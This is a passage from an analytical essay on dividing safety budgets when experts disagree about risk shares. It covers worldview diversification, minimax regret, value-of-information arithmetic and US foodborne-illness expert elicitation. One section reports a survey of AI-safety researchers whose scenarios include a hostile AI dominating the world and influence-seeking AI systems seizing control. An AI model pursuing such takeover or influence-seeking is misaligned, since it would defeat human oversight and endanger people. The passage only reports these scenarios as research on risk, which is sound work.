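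Karnofsky's main reason for dividing the money is that returns diminish. He guesses that giving ten times as much to one of these causes would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten causes, and the best does five times as much good as any of the others with the same money. Giving the best cause all the money would achieve 10 units of good (5 × 2), whereas giving each cause a tenth would achieve 14 (5 + 9). He adds that this doesn't require an even split, and that it isn't a reason for someone donating $100,000 a year to diversify, because a donor that small can't exhaust a cause's best opportunities.

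He also argues that spreading money is fair, because people with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would become rich, that whoever did should put some money into the others' causes. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, now puts the moral argument first. It says there may be no common scale for comparing, say, animal suffering with the survival of future generations, and accepts that dividing the money will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

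This moral argument doesn't apply to most disagreements about risk shares. If one expert attributes 80% of salmonella cases to poultry and another attributes 20%, they disagree about a fact. A case of salmonella counts the same for both, so neither side is owed part of the budget. The argument would apply if their estimates also reflected different values, such as how many illnesses are as bad as one death. Otherwise, the case for spreading resources has to rest on uncertainty and diminishing returns.

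### Two panels with the same average

Suppose a funder has 10 million to divide between two equally tractable risks, A and B, which together account for all of some harm. Two panels of experts estimate each risk's share. On the first panel, half the experts give A 80% and half give it 20%. On the second, everyone gives A 50%. The funder thinks the first panel's two camps are equally likely to be right, and must decide once, with no chance to adjust after learning which is.

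If returns are constant, each million yields a benefit equal to the share of the risk it goes to. The possible results are:

| Budget | First panel, if A's share is 80% | First panel, if A's share is 20% | First panel, average | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Half on each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All on B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Every budget has an expected benefit of 5 with either panel, so a funder who cares only about expected benefit has no reason to treat the two panels differently. As with proportional funding, only the mean share matters, because the benefit is linear in the share.

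Diminishing returns would make this funder divide the money, but in the same way for both panels. If returns are logarithmic, which is the case where proportional funding is exactly right, each risk gets 5 million whether the experts are split or unanimous. Karnofsky's calculation with ten causes doesn't depend on disagreement either, since it takes the value of each cause as known. Disagreement helps his case only indirectly, because a funder who gives some credence to several camps will tend to arrive at similar expected values for their favoured causes, and modest diminishing returns are then enough to spread the money. But those expected values already include the effect of the disagreement, so spreading the money further because the experts disagree would count it twice.

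### When disagreement itself changes the budget

Disagreement matters to a funder who is averse to bad outcomes. Suppose seven of twelve experts give A 80% and five give it 20%, for a mean of 55%. With constant returns, a funder who maximises expected benefit puts everything on A, for an expected benefit of 5.5. A more cautious funder might value an increase in benefit from 2 to 4 as much as one from 4 to 8. If this funder weights the experts equally, the best budget puts about 64% on A, and the benefit is 5.8 if the majority is right and 4.2 if the minority is. If all twelve experts had said 55% and the cautious funder had treated that figure as certain, the best budget would have put everything on A.

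*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses simulations to compare simple rules for a funder who is cautious in this way. Funding only the cause with the highest expected value was right most often, but it did worse when it was wrong. Funding causes in proportion to their estimated value came closest, on average, to the ideal allocation. This is a second reason to fund causes proportionally, and it doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

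A commenter on the post doubts that altruists should be cautious at all. Suppose a funder can choose between a 60% chance of helping two people and the certainty of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently cautious funder takes the certainty, although both people would prefer the gamble because it raises their individual chance of help from 50% to 60%. The post's author replies that risk neutrality has strange implications too, such as paying any price for a gamble with infinite expected value. The commenter points out that caution alone doesn't remove that problem. The two-person example seems more relevant to a safety budget, since no funder will be offered an infinite gamble but many choose between a safe programme and a riskier, more promising one.

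When the aim is to prevent a single catastrophe, ordinary caution makes no difference to how a funder should divide a budget. The catastrophe either happens or does not, so the best budget is the one that makes it least likely, however terrible the funder thinks it would be. To prefer a divided budget out of caution, the funder would have to dislike being unsure of the probability itself. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it departs from standard expected utility theory. In food safety, where the number of illnesses can take many values, ordinary caution can still favour dividing the money.

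Disagreement about shares also changes the best budget when the same experts disagree about the total risk. Suppose the experts who attribute 80% of the risk to A put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and those who attribute 20% to A put it at 5%. The first camp puts the chance of a catastrophe from A at 16% and the second puts it at 1%, for an average of 8.5%. Both camps put the chance of a catastrophe from B at 4%. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, A should get 68% of the money, even though its mean share of the risk is 50%.

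Tractability can have a similar effect. Suppose everyone agrees on the total risk, but the experts who give A 80% think it half as tractable as B, while the others think the two equally tractable. Share times tractability then averages 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so A should get 37.5% of the budget. In both cases the funder is still maximising expected benefit. Neither correlation is a general reason to spread the budget, since each can shift an even split towards one risk. A funder needs to know each expert's views on the total and on tractability, which a table of average shares leaves out.

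### Minimising the largest regret

When a funder can't put credible probabilities on which camp is right, Manski favours a rule that doesn't need them, minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A budget's regret is how much less benefit it yields than the best budget the funder could have chosen with full knowledge. Under this rule, the funder chooses the budget whose largest possible regret is smallest.

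Suppose returns are constant and the funder believes only that A's share lies somewhere between 20% and 80%. The largest regrets occur at the two ends of the range:

| Budget of 10 million | Regret if A's share is 80% | Regret if A's share is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Half on each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All on B | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Moving money from the even split towards A would lower the regret at 80% but raise it at 20%, and moving money towards B would do the opposite. The even split therefore minimizes the largest regret.

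Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general formula for two options. Let M(A) be the most by which A could turn out better than B, and M(B) the most by which B could turn out better than A. Then:

**fraction of the budget for A = M(A) ÷ [M(A) + M(B)]**

Here both quantities are 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), so A gets half. If A's share lay between 40% and 80%, M(A) would still be 0.6 but M(B) would fall to 0.2, and A would get 75%. If the whole range lay above 50%, A would certainly be the larger risk and would get everything. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, shows that the rule also leads to a divided allocation in many problems where welfare isn't linear.

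The rule can conflict sharply with maximising expected benefit. A funder whose mean for A is 55% would put the whole 10 million on A if returns are constant, while one who minimised the largest regret over the range from 20% to 80% would still divide it evenly. By the first funder's estimate, the even split lowers expected benefit from 5.5 units to 5, but it also reduces the largest possible regret from 6 to 3. Some people would accept the lower expected benefit to limit regret, and others would not.

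The allocations from minimax regret and from maximising expected benefit differ much less when returns diminish. If estimates of A's share of the risk range from 40% to 80% and returns are logarithmic, a funder using minimax regret would give A about 61% of the money, while one maximising expected benefit with a mean estimate of 60% would give it 60%. The choice of rule matters most when returns are nearly constant, for example when a small funder adds to fields that are already large.

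### Objections to minimax regret

Savage called an older rule, maximin, "ultrapessimistic". The rule is to choose the budget whose worst possible result is best. In the two-risk example with constant returns, it leads to an even split for any range that includes 50%, because an even split always yields 5 and any other budget could yield less. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a related result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that an even division among many options approximately maximises the worst-case expected value when all are similarly and highly uncertain. Manski (2019) argues in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that minimax regret is less pessimistic because it compares each result with what was achievable. The two-risk example supports this, since a range from 40% to 80% moves the regret-minimising budget to 75% on A but leaves the maximin budget at 50%.

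A more serious problem for expert panels is that minimax regret depends on the highest and lowest estimates, not on how many experts are near each. If 19 of 20 experts gave A 80% and one gave it 20%, the mean would be 77%, yet the rule would still divide the money evenly. If one expert on an evenly divided panel of 20 raised an estimate from 80% to 95%, the mean would rise by less than a point, but A's share of the budget would rise from 50% to 60%. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* concedes that the upper bounds in its version of the argument "must be pulled out of a hat".

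Defenders of spreading can reply that maximising expected benefit has a similar weakness. With constant returns, the entire budget moves from B to A when the mean estimate of A's share rises from 49% to 51%. Manski adds that Bayesians, who put probabilities on every possibility, have never agreed on which probabilities to use when evidence is thin, and that the choice affects the decision. He also describes a compromise in which the planner sets upper and lower limits on the probabilities and minimises the largest average regret. If a funder judges that the 19 experts who agree have at least a 90% chance of being right, A's expected share is between 74% and 80%, and all the money goes to A. This seems a better way to use a lopsided panel than giving B half the budget because of one dissenter, though the funder has to justify the 90% figure.

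The best-known objection concerns irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an agency can run only one programme, and two camps of experts disagree about how much each would achieve:

| Programme | Benefit if the first camp is right | Benefit if the second camp is right |
|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 10 | 3 |
| Eggs | 5 | 7 |
| Produce | 0 | 12 |

If only poultry and eggs are available, the largest regret is 4 for poultry and 5 for eggs, so the agency chooses poultry. Adding produce raises the best achievable benefit in the last column from 7 to 12. The largest regrets become 9 for poultry, 5 for eggs and 10 for produce, so the agency switches to eggs. Its choice between poultry and eggs therefore depends on whether produce is available, even though it doesn't choose produce. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect in 1954, and some decision theorists still agree. *Minimax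 decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds the problem very widespread. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that it never arises under a rule closely related to maximin.

Manski answers that the inconsistency matters only if it reduces welfare. He points out that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. Also, if a new option would not beat the best existing one in any state, adding it has no effect unless the agency chooses it. Adding produce changed the decision because it would be the best programme if the second camp were right, which made it relevant to what the agency stood to lose. Even so, officials who draw up the list of options could steer the budget by adding a programme that they know nobody will fund.

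The rule also covers only the possibilities that the funder has listed. Manski says that decision theory doesn't deal with unknown unknowns. If A's true share were 10%, outside the range of the experts' estimates, the regret of an even split would be 4, above the maximum of 3 calculated from those estimates. Dividing money between the experts' camps gives little protection against something they have all overlooked.

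### Dividing money in practice

Splitting a budget works badly when a programme needs a minimum amount to achieve anything. If an effective programme against either risk costs 8 million, spending 5 million on each accomplishes nothing, so the funder has to choose one. Manski acknowledges a different obstacle in climate policy. Governments could impose different emissions rules on different households and firms, but everyone shares one climate, so a mistaken rule would also harm people it didn't cover.

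Fixed allocations can waste money as well. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) shows that giving each cause a set amount every year implies inconsistent values from year to year. Suppose an extra million would prevent 10 cases through programme A and 20 through programme B this year, and the reverse next year. If A lends B a million now and B repays it next year, each programme prevents 10 more cases over the two years. Letting the programmes trade like this might remove the flaw, though comparing them would take more work.

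A funder can also use the disagreement to rule out bad budgets without committing to minimax regret. *Robust portfolio decision analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) developed such a method for energy research. It eliminates an option if another does at least as well under every set of beliefs and better under some. On the panel split between 80% and 20%, with logarithmic returns, this eliminates any budget that gives A more than 80% or less than 20%, because both camps would prefer a less extreme one. With constant returns, it would eliminate nothing in the two-risk example, because each camp would put all the money on a different risk, so any change that one camp prefers is worse according to the other. The method doesn't choose among the budgets that remain. *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff) applied this approach to experts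 and climate models that disagree, and found that the disagreement shrank under more stringent climate policy.

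## The case for research before reallocation

A funder whose experts disagree can also pay for research to find out which of them is right. Supporters of this approach see wide disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. They would leave the existing budget roughly as it is, spend the first new money on research into the disputed risk shares, and reallocate the rest once the results are in.

American food regulators faced this argument in the late 2000s, when they proposed sending inspectors mainly to riskier plants instead of spreading inspections evenly or at random. According to *Resources*, the magazine of Resources for the Future, consumer groups objected partly because they thought the data were too poor to support the change. Hoffmann and Hooker (2009), in *Emerging Issues in Food Safety*, called for more research into where the food supply is vulnerable, so that government and industry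 could better target their controls.

A funder who maximises expected benefit can usually divide the money using only the experts' mean risk shares. How much the experts disagree still matters when the funder decides whether to pay for a study. A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the budget, which it couldn't do if the experts were unanimous and certain.

### Three measures of missing knowledge

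The American food survey contains the most detailed version of this view. Hoffmann and colleagues received 44 completed surveys, with 34 to 40 answers for each pathogen because experts could skip the ones they didn't know. The journal version, *Using Expert Elicitation To Link Foodborne Illnesses in the United States* (Hoffmann, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2007), gives the number of experts as 42. The team knew of no similar task with known answers on which to test the experts and pick out the best, so they used the whole panel's answers to map where knowledge was weak.

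The team calculated three measures for each of the 121 pairings of the 11 pathogens with the 11 foods. The spread was the standard deviation of the experts' best estimates (roughly, how far a typical estimate lies from the mean). Individual uncertainty was the average width of the experts' 90% ranges. The third measure was the distance between the experts' estimates and the share calculated from outbreak records.

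There was little disagreement about most pathogen-food pairs. In both the expert estimates and the outbreak records, 69 of the 121 pairs each account for less than 5% of a pathogen's cases. The median spread was about 4 percentage points, but it reached 35 points for norovirus in seafood.

Some of the results support the idea that disagreement reflects missing evidence. The spread was smaller for pathogens with more outbreaks on record. It also fell by about 2 points for each step up in the experts' self-rated expertise on a pathogen, measured on a five-point scale. However, more study evidently doesn't always bring agreement, since the pairs with the largest spreads included salmonella in poultry and listeria in luncheon meat, which were among the most studied.

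A small spread can also result from the scale. If nearly everyone thinks a food causes about 2% of cases, nobody can be far below the average, so the estimates have little room to differ. The same happens near 100%. The spread was widest for pairs with shares near the middle of the scale, where an error would also move the most money.

The correlation between spread and individual uncertainty was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Experts were usually less certain where they disagreed more, which is encouraging. Part of this correlation must come from the many pairs with tiny shares, for which both measures are close to zero. Among the larger shares, the two measures can differ considerably. For listeria in luncheon meat, the spread was 21 points and the average range was 37 points wide. For norovirus in seafood, the spread was 35 points but the average range was only 23 points wide.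 With estimates so far apart and ranges so narrow, many of the norovirus ranges probably missed the true value.

### The eight-cell scheme

Hoffmann and colleagues classed each measure as high or low, which gives eight combinations, and suggested how a risk manager might respond to each. They also published the approach in *Elicitation from Large, Heterogeneous Expert Panels* (2007). Three rows of the table cover two combinations each because, in those cases, the distance from outbreak data makes little difference to the advice.

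| Individual uncertainty | Spread | Distance from outbreak data | Suggested response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Small | Trust the estimate | Vibrio in seafood |
| Low | Low | Large | Review the existing literature | Yersinia in luncheon meat |
| Low | High | Small or large | Bring experts together to find out why they differ | Campylobacter in eggs |
| High | Low | Small or large | Consider new epidemiological research | Cyclospora in produce |
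| High | High | Small or large | Commission new research, especially if the share is large | Cryptosporidium in produce |

The yersinia example shows that resolving a disagreement between experts and data may not require new data. Outbreak records attributed 21.4% of yersinia infections to luncheon meat, while the experts' mean estimate was 1.8%. When experts are confident and agree with each other but not with the records, they presumably know something that isn't in the records. *Resources* gives campylobacter in produce as a similar case and suggests that the experts were drawing on other evidence, such as studies of where the bacteria live. Collecting that evidence from published work would cost much less than tracing thousands of new infections.

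For Cyclospora in produce, by contrast, everyone seemed to agree, since the experts' mean was 96% and the outbreak figure was 100%, but the average expert's range was 24 points wide. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that more research might be worthwhile despite the apparent agreement. The case for research is stronger for Cryptosporidium in produce, because the experts attributed 60% of cases to produce on average, with a spread of 31 points and an average range of 47.

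The team thought it unlikely that experts would be divided and still agree with outbreak data. Shigella in produce comes close to being an exception. The experts' mean of 60% almost matched the outbreak figure of 62%, but their spread was 30 points, and 43% of the experts gave ranges that excluded the outbreak figure.

The scheme is more useful for identifying what kind of knowledge is missing than for setting priorities. It has no numerical thresholds for "high" and "low", and it ignores the cost of a study. The examples where experts were confident but disagreed, campylobacter in eggs and cyclospora in game, aren't on the team's list of 43 pairs for which either method gave a share of at least 5%. A meeting to resolve the disagreement about game would hardly change anyone's budget, and norovirus in seafood looks like a much better subject for one. Hoffmann and colleagues recognised this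 gap and named an analysis of the value of further information as the next step.

### Campylobacter, twenty years later

Two of the survey's four largest disagreements with outbreak data concerned campylobacter. On average, the experts attributed 72% of foodborne cases to poultry and 5% to produce. The outbreak records gave poultry 6% and produce 49%, with another 25% for dairy. Every expert who answered gave a range for poultry that excluded the outbreak figure. (The slides that Hoffmann and colleagues showed officials in 2007 seem to have the two labels swapped, since they list produce as the experts' choice.)

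Hoffmann, Fischbeck and colleagues (2008) argued in *Informing risk-mitigation priorities using uncertainty measures derived from heterogeneous expert panels* that historical data and a large, varied expert panel can each be used to check the other. The panel's doubts about the campylobacter data were justified. The Interagency Food Safety Analytics Collaboration (IFSAC), a group from three American agencies, uses outbreaks to estimate the share of illness each food causes. According to its latest report (IFSAC, 2026), unpasteurised milk caused 164 of the 180 campylobacter outbreaks linked to dairy, and chicken liver products caused 54 of the 85 linked to chicken. Few Americans consume either, so these outbreaks provide little evidence of how most people catch the infection.

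Genetic evidence has since provided an estimate that doesn't depend on outbreaks. Campylobacter adapts to the animals it lives in, which leaves traces in its genome. In *Machine learning to attribute the source of Campylobacter infections*, Pascoe, Futcher and colleagues (2024) compared the genomes of bacteria from 8,856 patients with 16,703 from possible sources, such as chickens, cattle and wild birds. To test their method, they hid the origins of a third of the known samples, and it identified about 90% of those correctly. They attributed 68% of the human infections to poultry and 28% to cattle.

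The 68% figure is close to the experts' 72% partly by luck. The genetic method identifies the animal the bacteria came from, whereas the experts were asked about the food people ate. If juice from raw chicken contaminates a salad, the genetic method counts the infection as poultry, but the survey could count it as produce. Pascoe and colleagues report that poultry's share of infections rose from 22.8% in 2009 to 71.0% in 2018, so the agreement might have been much worse in another year. Even so, the new evidence supports the experts' main claim that poultry matters far more than outbreaks suggest.

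That evidence arrived 18 years after the survey, and official statistics still don't include it. IFSAC publishes no shares for campylobacter and is exploring other methods, including genomic ones. Progress on *Toxoplasma* has been even slower. Its shares for pork, beef and game were among the most disputed in the survey, and *Resources* identified it as a clear case for research. Two decades later, the WHO still had to rely on expert estimates for it. *Source attribution of foodborne pathogens in the Netherlands using structured expert elicitation* (Wijnen, Nane and colleagues, 2026) similarly relied on experts because data are scarce and empirical studies are uncertain.

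A settled share can also go out of date. Agreement on E. coli O157 was strong in the 2006 survey. The experts attributed 68% of cases to beef and 18% to produce, close to the 73% and 15% in outbreak records. IFSAC now attributes 68% to vegetable row crops, such as leafy greens, and 19% to beef. Beef may have become safer, salads riskier, or investigators better at tracing outbreaks to salads. A regulator who had treated the 2006 answer as permanent would still put beef ahead of produce, the reverse of the order in IFSAC's current estimate.

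### Disagreement about how an AI catastrophe would happen

Researchers who study risks from advanced AI have drawn the same conclusion from their own disagreements. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. They published a summary in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

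- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these systems take control once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans, or make one much worse.
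- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.

The medians were nearly level, at 10% to 12.5% for the five named scenarios and 20% for "other", but individual respondents divided the risk much less evenly. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The interquartile ranges were 15 to 31 points wide. For the first scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

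Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die). Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* concludes that people in the field "don't have a specific unified picture of what will go wrong". It also cites the fuller results, in which respondents' estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%.

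In Hoffmann and colleagues' scheme, this would count as high spread and high individual uncertainty, which calls for new research. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett made a similar recommendation, seeing a lot of value in developing the scenarios further and looking for new ones. The first scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, though respondents didn't consider it more likely. Most of the scenarios respondents described under "other" had no public write-up, so nobody could have examined them closely.

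The three researchers had doubts about their own advice, because people had already tried to resolve these disagreements without success, which could mean that progress is hard. But they argued that those attempts had been small and that plenty of easy work remained. They also said they would design many parts of the survey differently if they ran it again, and asked readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

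One reader objected that knowing what is likely to go wrong doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett agreed and said that they had asked only about threats. To set a budget, a funder needs to know how tractable each risk is as well as how large. If the funder spends its money on studying scenarios instead of testing ways to prevent them, it may end up with the less useful information.

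Later work hasn't shown whether the disagreement is shrinking. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett held back their full results and said they might publish them later. Another researcher was already planning a survey on the components of scenarios, such as how quickly AI improves, because there were tens of millions of possible combinations. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is much larger than the 2020 survey, but its participants estimated the absolute probabilities of 24 overlapping risks, so its results can't be compared with the earlier shares.

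AI risk differs from food safety most in what research could find. A laboratory can sequence bacteria from thousands of patients, but there are no past AI catastrophes to sample. Researchers can test some of a scenario's assumptions on existing AI systems, such as whether training makes those systems seek influence. They can also check whether the scenario's steps are consistent with each other. Either kind of work might change experts' estimates of the risk shares, but neither would reveal the true shares.

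### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the improvement that a funder can expect in a decision from having a question answered first. Take the earlier panel, split evenly between 80% and 20% for risk A, with 10 million to divide and logarithmic returns. Without a study, the funder gives each risk 5 million, and the expected benefit is:

**without an answer: ln(5) = 1.609**

If a study reveals which camp is right, the funder can give 8 million to the larger risk and 2 million to the smaller:

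**with an answer: 0.8 × ln(8) + 0.2 × ln(2) = 1.802**

Knowing which camp is right is therefore worth 0.193. Because the two shares add up to 1, multiplying the whole budget by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the benefit. Since ln(1.21) is about 0.193, this knowledge is worth as much as a 21% larger budget.

The funder should pay at most the amount that would make the final benefit the same as it would be without the study. Dividing 10 million by 1.21 gives about 8.25 million, so the limit is 1.75 million, or 17.5% of the budget. At that price, the funder would have 6.6 million left for the larger risk and 1.65 million for the smaller, which would do as much good as spending 5 million on each without the study. Any cheaper study that is certain to settle the matter is worth funding.

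The limit depends heavily on how far apart the camps are:

| The two camps' estimates of A's share | Value of the answer | Equivalent increase in budget | Most worth paying, as part of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.020 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.082 | 9% | 7.9% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.193 | 21% | 17.5% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.368 | 44% | 30.8% |

Doubling the distance between the camps makes the answer at least four times as valuable. This scaling is the best argument for paying attention to disagreement, because all four panels have the same mean and would lead to the same even split if only the mean were used. It also shows that moderate disagreement justifies very little research.

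A rough version of the calculation works for panels with more than two opinions. If every expert is equally likely to be right, the value of settling one source's share is approximately:

**value ≈ (spread)² ÷ [2 × mean share × (1 − mean share)]**

Here the spread is the standard deviation, written as a fraction. For the American survey, this gives about 0.06 for salmonella in poultry, 0.09 for campylobacter in poultry, 0.20 for cryptosporidium in produce and 0.27 for norovirus in seafood. An agency could justify spending up to about 6% of its salmonella budget on the poultry question and up to 24% of its norovirus budget on the seafood question. These figures are probably too high, because they count all disagreement between experts as real doubt about the truth, and some experts may simply have been misinformed.

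Resolving a disagreement between experts is valuable only if the answer could change how the funder allocates its money. If returns are constant and a panel is split between putting A's share of the risk at 80% and at 20%, the funder could justify paying up to 3.75 million of its 10 million for the answer, because it could then put the rest on the larger risk instead of guessing. But if the camps said 90% and 60%, the funder would put everything on A whichever camp was right, so the answer would be worth nothing.

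The value also doesn't depend on whether the experts disagree with each other or are each unsure. If every expert said that A's share was equally likely to be 80% or 20%, the answer would still be worth 0.193 to the funder. But unsure experts would support the study, while an expert who was certain of 80% would expect it to confirm that figure and would rather see the money moved at once.

The same arithmetic applies to tractability. If two risks had equal shares but one was four times as tractable, and nobody knew which, finding out would again be worth the same as a 21% larger budget. A small trial of a prevention programme might show which risk is more tractable sooner than any study could show which has the larger share. Other funders can also use a published answer, so if a study would improve how they all divide their spending, a group of them could reasonably pay much more for it than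 any one of them could alone.

### Slow and inconclusive studies

Few studies are certain to settle anything. Suppose a study of the same divided panel points to the right camp 80% of the time. If it favours the camp that gives A 80%, the funder should now expect A's share to be 68% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), and should give A 6.8 million instead of 8 million. The value of the study falls by about two-thirds:

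| Chance that the study points to the right camp | Best share of the budget for the favoured risk | Value of the study | Most worth paying, as part of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.193 | 17.5% |
| 90% | 74% | 0.120 | 11.3% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.066 | 6.4% |
| 70% | 62% | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| 60% | 56% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

A study is worth even less if it is slow. If the funder spends 1 million a year for ten years and the study takes five, its results can improve only the last five years' spending. It would then be worth spending at most 9.2% of the total budget on a perfectly reliable study, and at most 3.3% on one that is right 80% of the time. If that second study took eight years, the limit would be 1.3%.

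Research on AI scenarios probably belongs near the bottom of the table, since it is hard to imagine a study that would settle their shares of the risk. It can still be worth funding, because one per cent of a 100 million budget is 1 million, which could pay several people to write up and criticise neglected scenarios. The calculation supports doing this cheap work first, but not holding back most of a budget until researchers agree.

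### The cost of waiting

Critics of research before reallocation point out that harms such as illness continue during the research, and that a catastrophe may happen before it produces an answer. The existing budget may also rest on worse evidence than the experts' estimates do.

Campylobacter shows how large the cost could be. An agency that divided its campylobacter money according to the outbreak records in 2006 would have given 6% to poultry and 94% to everything else. If poultry's true share was 68% and returns are logarithmic, that budget would have done only as much good as a well-divided one about a quarter of its size. An agency that followed the experts and gave poultry 72% would have lost the equivalent of 0.4% of its budget. Hardly any agency would follow outbreak records so literally, and poultry's share may have been lower at the time. But an agency that waited for genetic evidence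 before moving any money would have waited until 2024 for a result that barely differed from the experts' estimate.

Supporters can accept this and still pay for the research. In the calculations above, the funder divides the money according to the best estimate available while the study runs, rather than stopping spending or keeping last year's budget, and changes the division when the answer comes. The only loss from the delay is then the benefit of knowing sooner.

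The case for waiting for research before changing a budget is strongest when the change would be hard to reverse. An agency that closes its egg laboratory to hire poultry inspectors may have to rebuild the laboratory if a study later supports spending more on egg safety. Waiting is sensible if the study will take one year and the laboratory took ten to build. But an agency that can move inspectors between plants in a week should not wait ten years for a study before moving them.

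## The case against steering budgets by such estimates

Proportional funding, diversification and research into disputed shares all rely on experts' estimates. Some critics oppose this, arguing that estimates of a risk like an AI catastrophe have so little basis that a budget based on them is no better founded than a guess, although it looks better founded.

### No reference class, no theory and no track record

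In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the principle that a government must justify limits on freedom to the people it restricts. So if officials restrict the release of AI models because of a forecast, they must justify that forecast to the people and companies who lose out. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for AI catastrophe.

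One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

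A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can estimate how often large ones happen from the way frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has equations for either that are comparable to those of physics.

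Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters with no past cases or theory to draw on can't rely on a record of being right about other things, since skill at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's forecast of an alien landing. They add that the usual scoring rules hardly penalise forecasters who exaggerate small probabilities. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that the other is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

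Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. Simply counting how many of the predicted events happen can take even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, because correct estimates would produce that result only 5% of the time. Counting can therefore reveal exaggeration where there are hundreds of similar rare events. The objection about track records depends mostly on the lack of hundreds of events similar to an AI catastrophe.

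Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasts are guesses, citing how widely they differ. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, was 0.38%.

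They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They mention reasons the estimates might be too low, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI. That is a reasonable rule for deciding when a government may restrict people's freedom, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

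Their argument is also narrower than their title suggests. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation dividing its own money doesn't owe the public the same justification, though it should still consider whether the numbers mean anything.

### Rival models behind one average

Keith (1996) raised a similar objection in climate research. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* argues that combining the judgments of experts who hold rival models can hide important disagreements. Because these experts disagree about how the causes fit together, averaging their answers one number at a time can give a result outside the range of all their predictions.

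Suppose one expert thinks that poultry causes 80% of a country's salmonella cases and that plant inspections would prevent 10% of those. Another thinks that poultry causes 20% and that inspections would prevent 90% of those. The first therefore expects inspections to prevent 8% of all cases, and the second expects 18%. An analyst who averages the experts' estimates of each quantity gets 50% for both and predicts that inspections will prevent 25% of all cases, which is more than either expert expects.

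The analyst could work out each expert's result separately and then average the results, which gives 13%. But the average still doesn't show why the experts differ. The first may believe that bacteria mostly reach the meat after it leaves the plant. If that is right, the agency should spend its money further down the supply chain. Counting the experts on each side doesn't show which side is right either. If nine out of ten learned the same model from the same textbook, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to nine.

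The dispute returned when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was preparing its fourth assessment. It had published 40 greenhouse gas emissions scenarios without saying how likely each was, and some contributors wanted probabilities that represented a scientific consensus. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) argued against relying on such probabilities. They described climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or which values to use in ranking the results.

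Critics argue that under deep uncertainty, elicited probabilities may describe the world poorly, and decisions based on them may put resources in the wrong places or concentrate them too narrowly. A consensus figure may not end the argument, since people tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their own values and priorities. Research may also suffer, because analysts who think their job is to reduce uncertainty may concentrate on whatever they can measure precisely.

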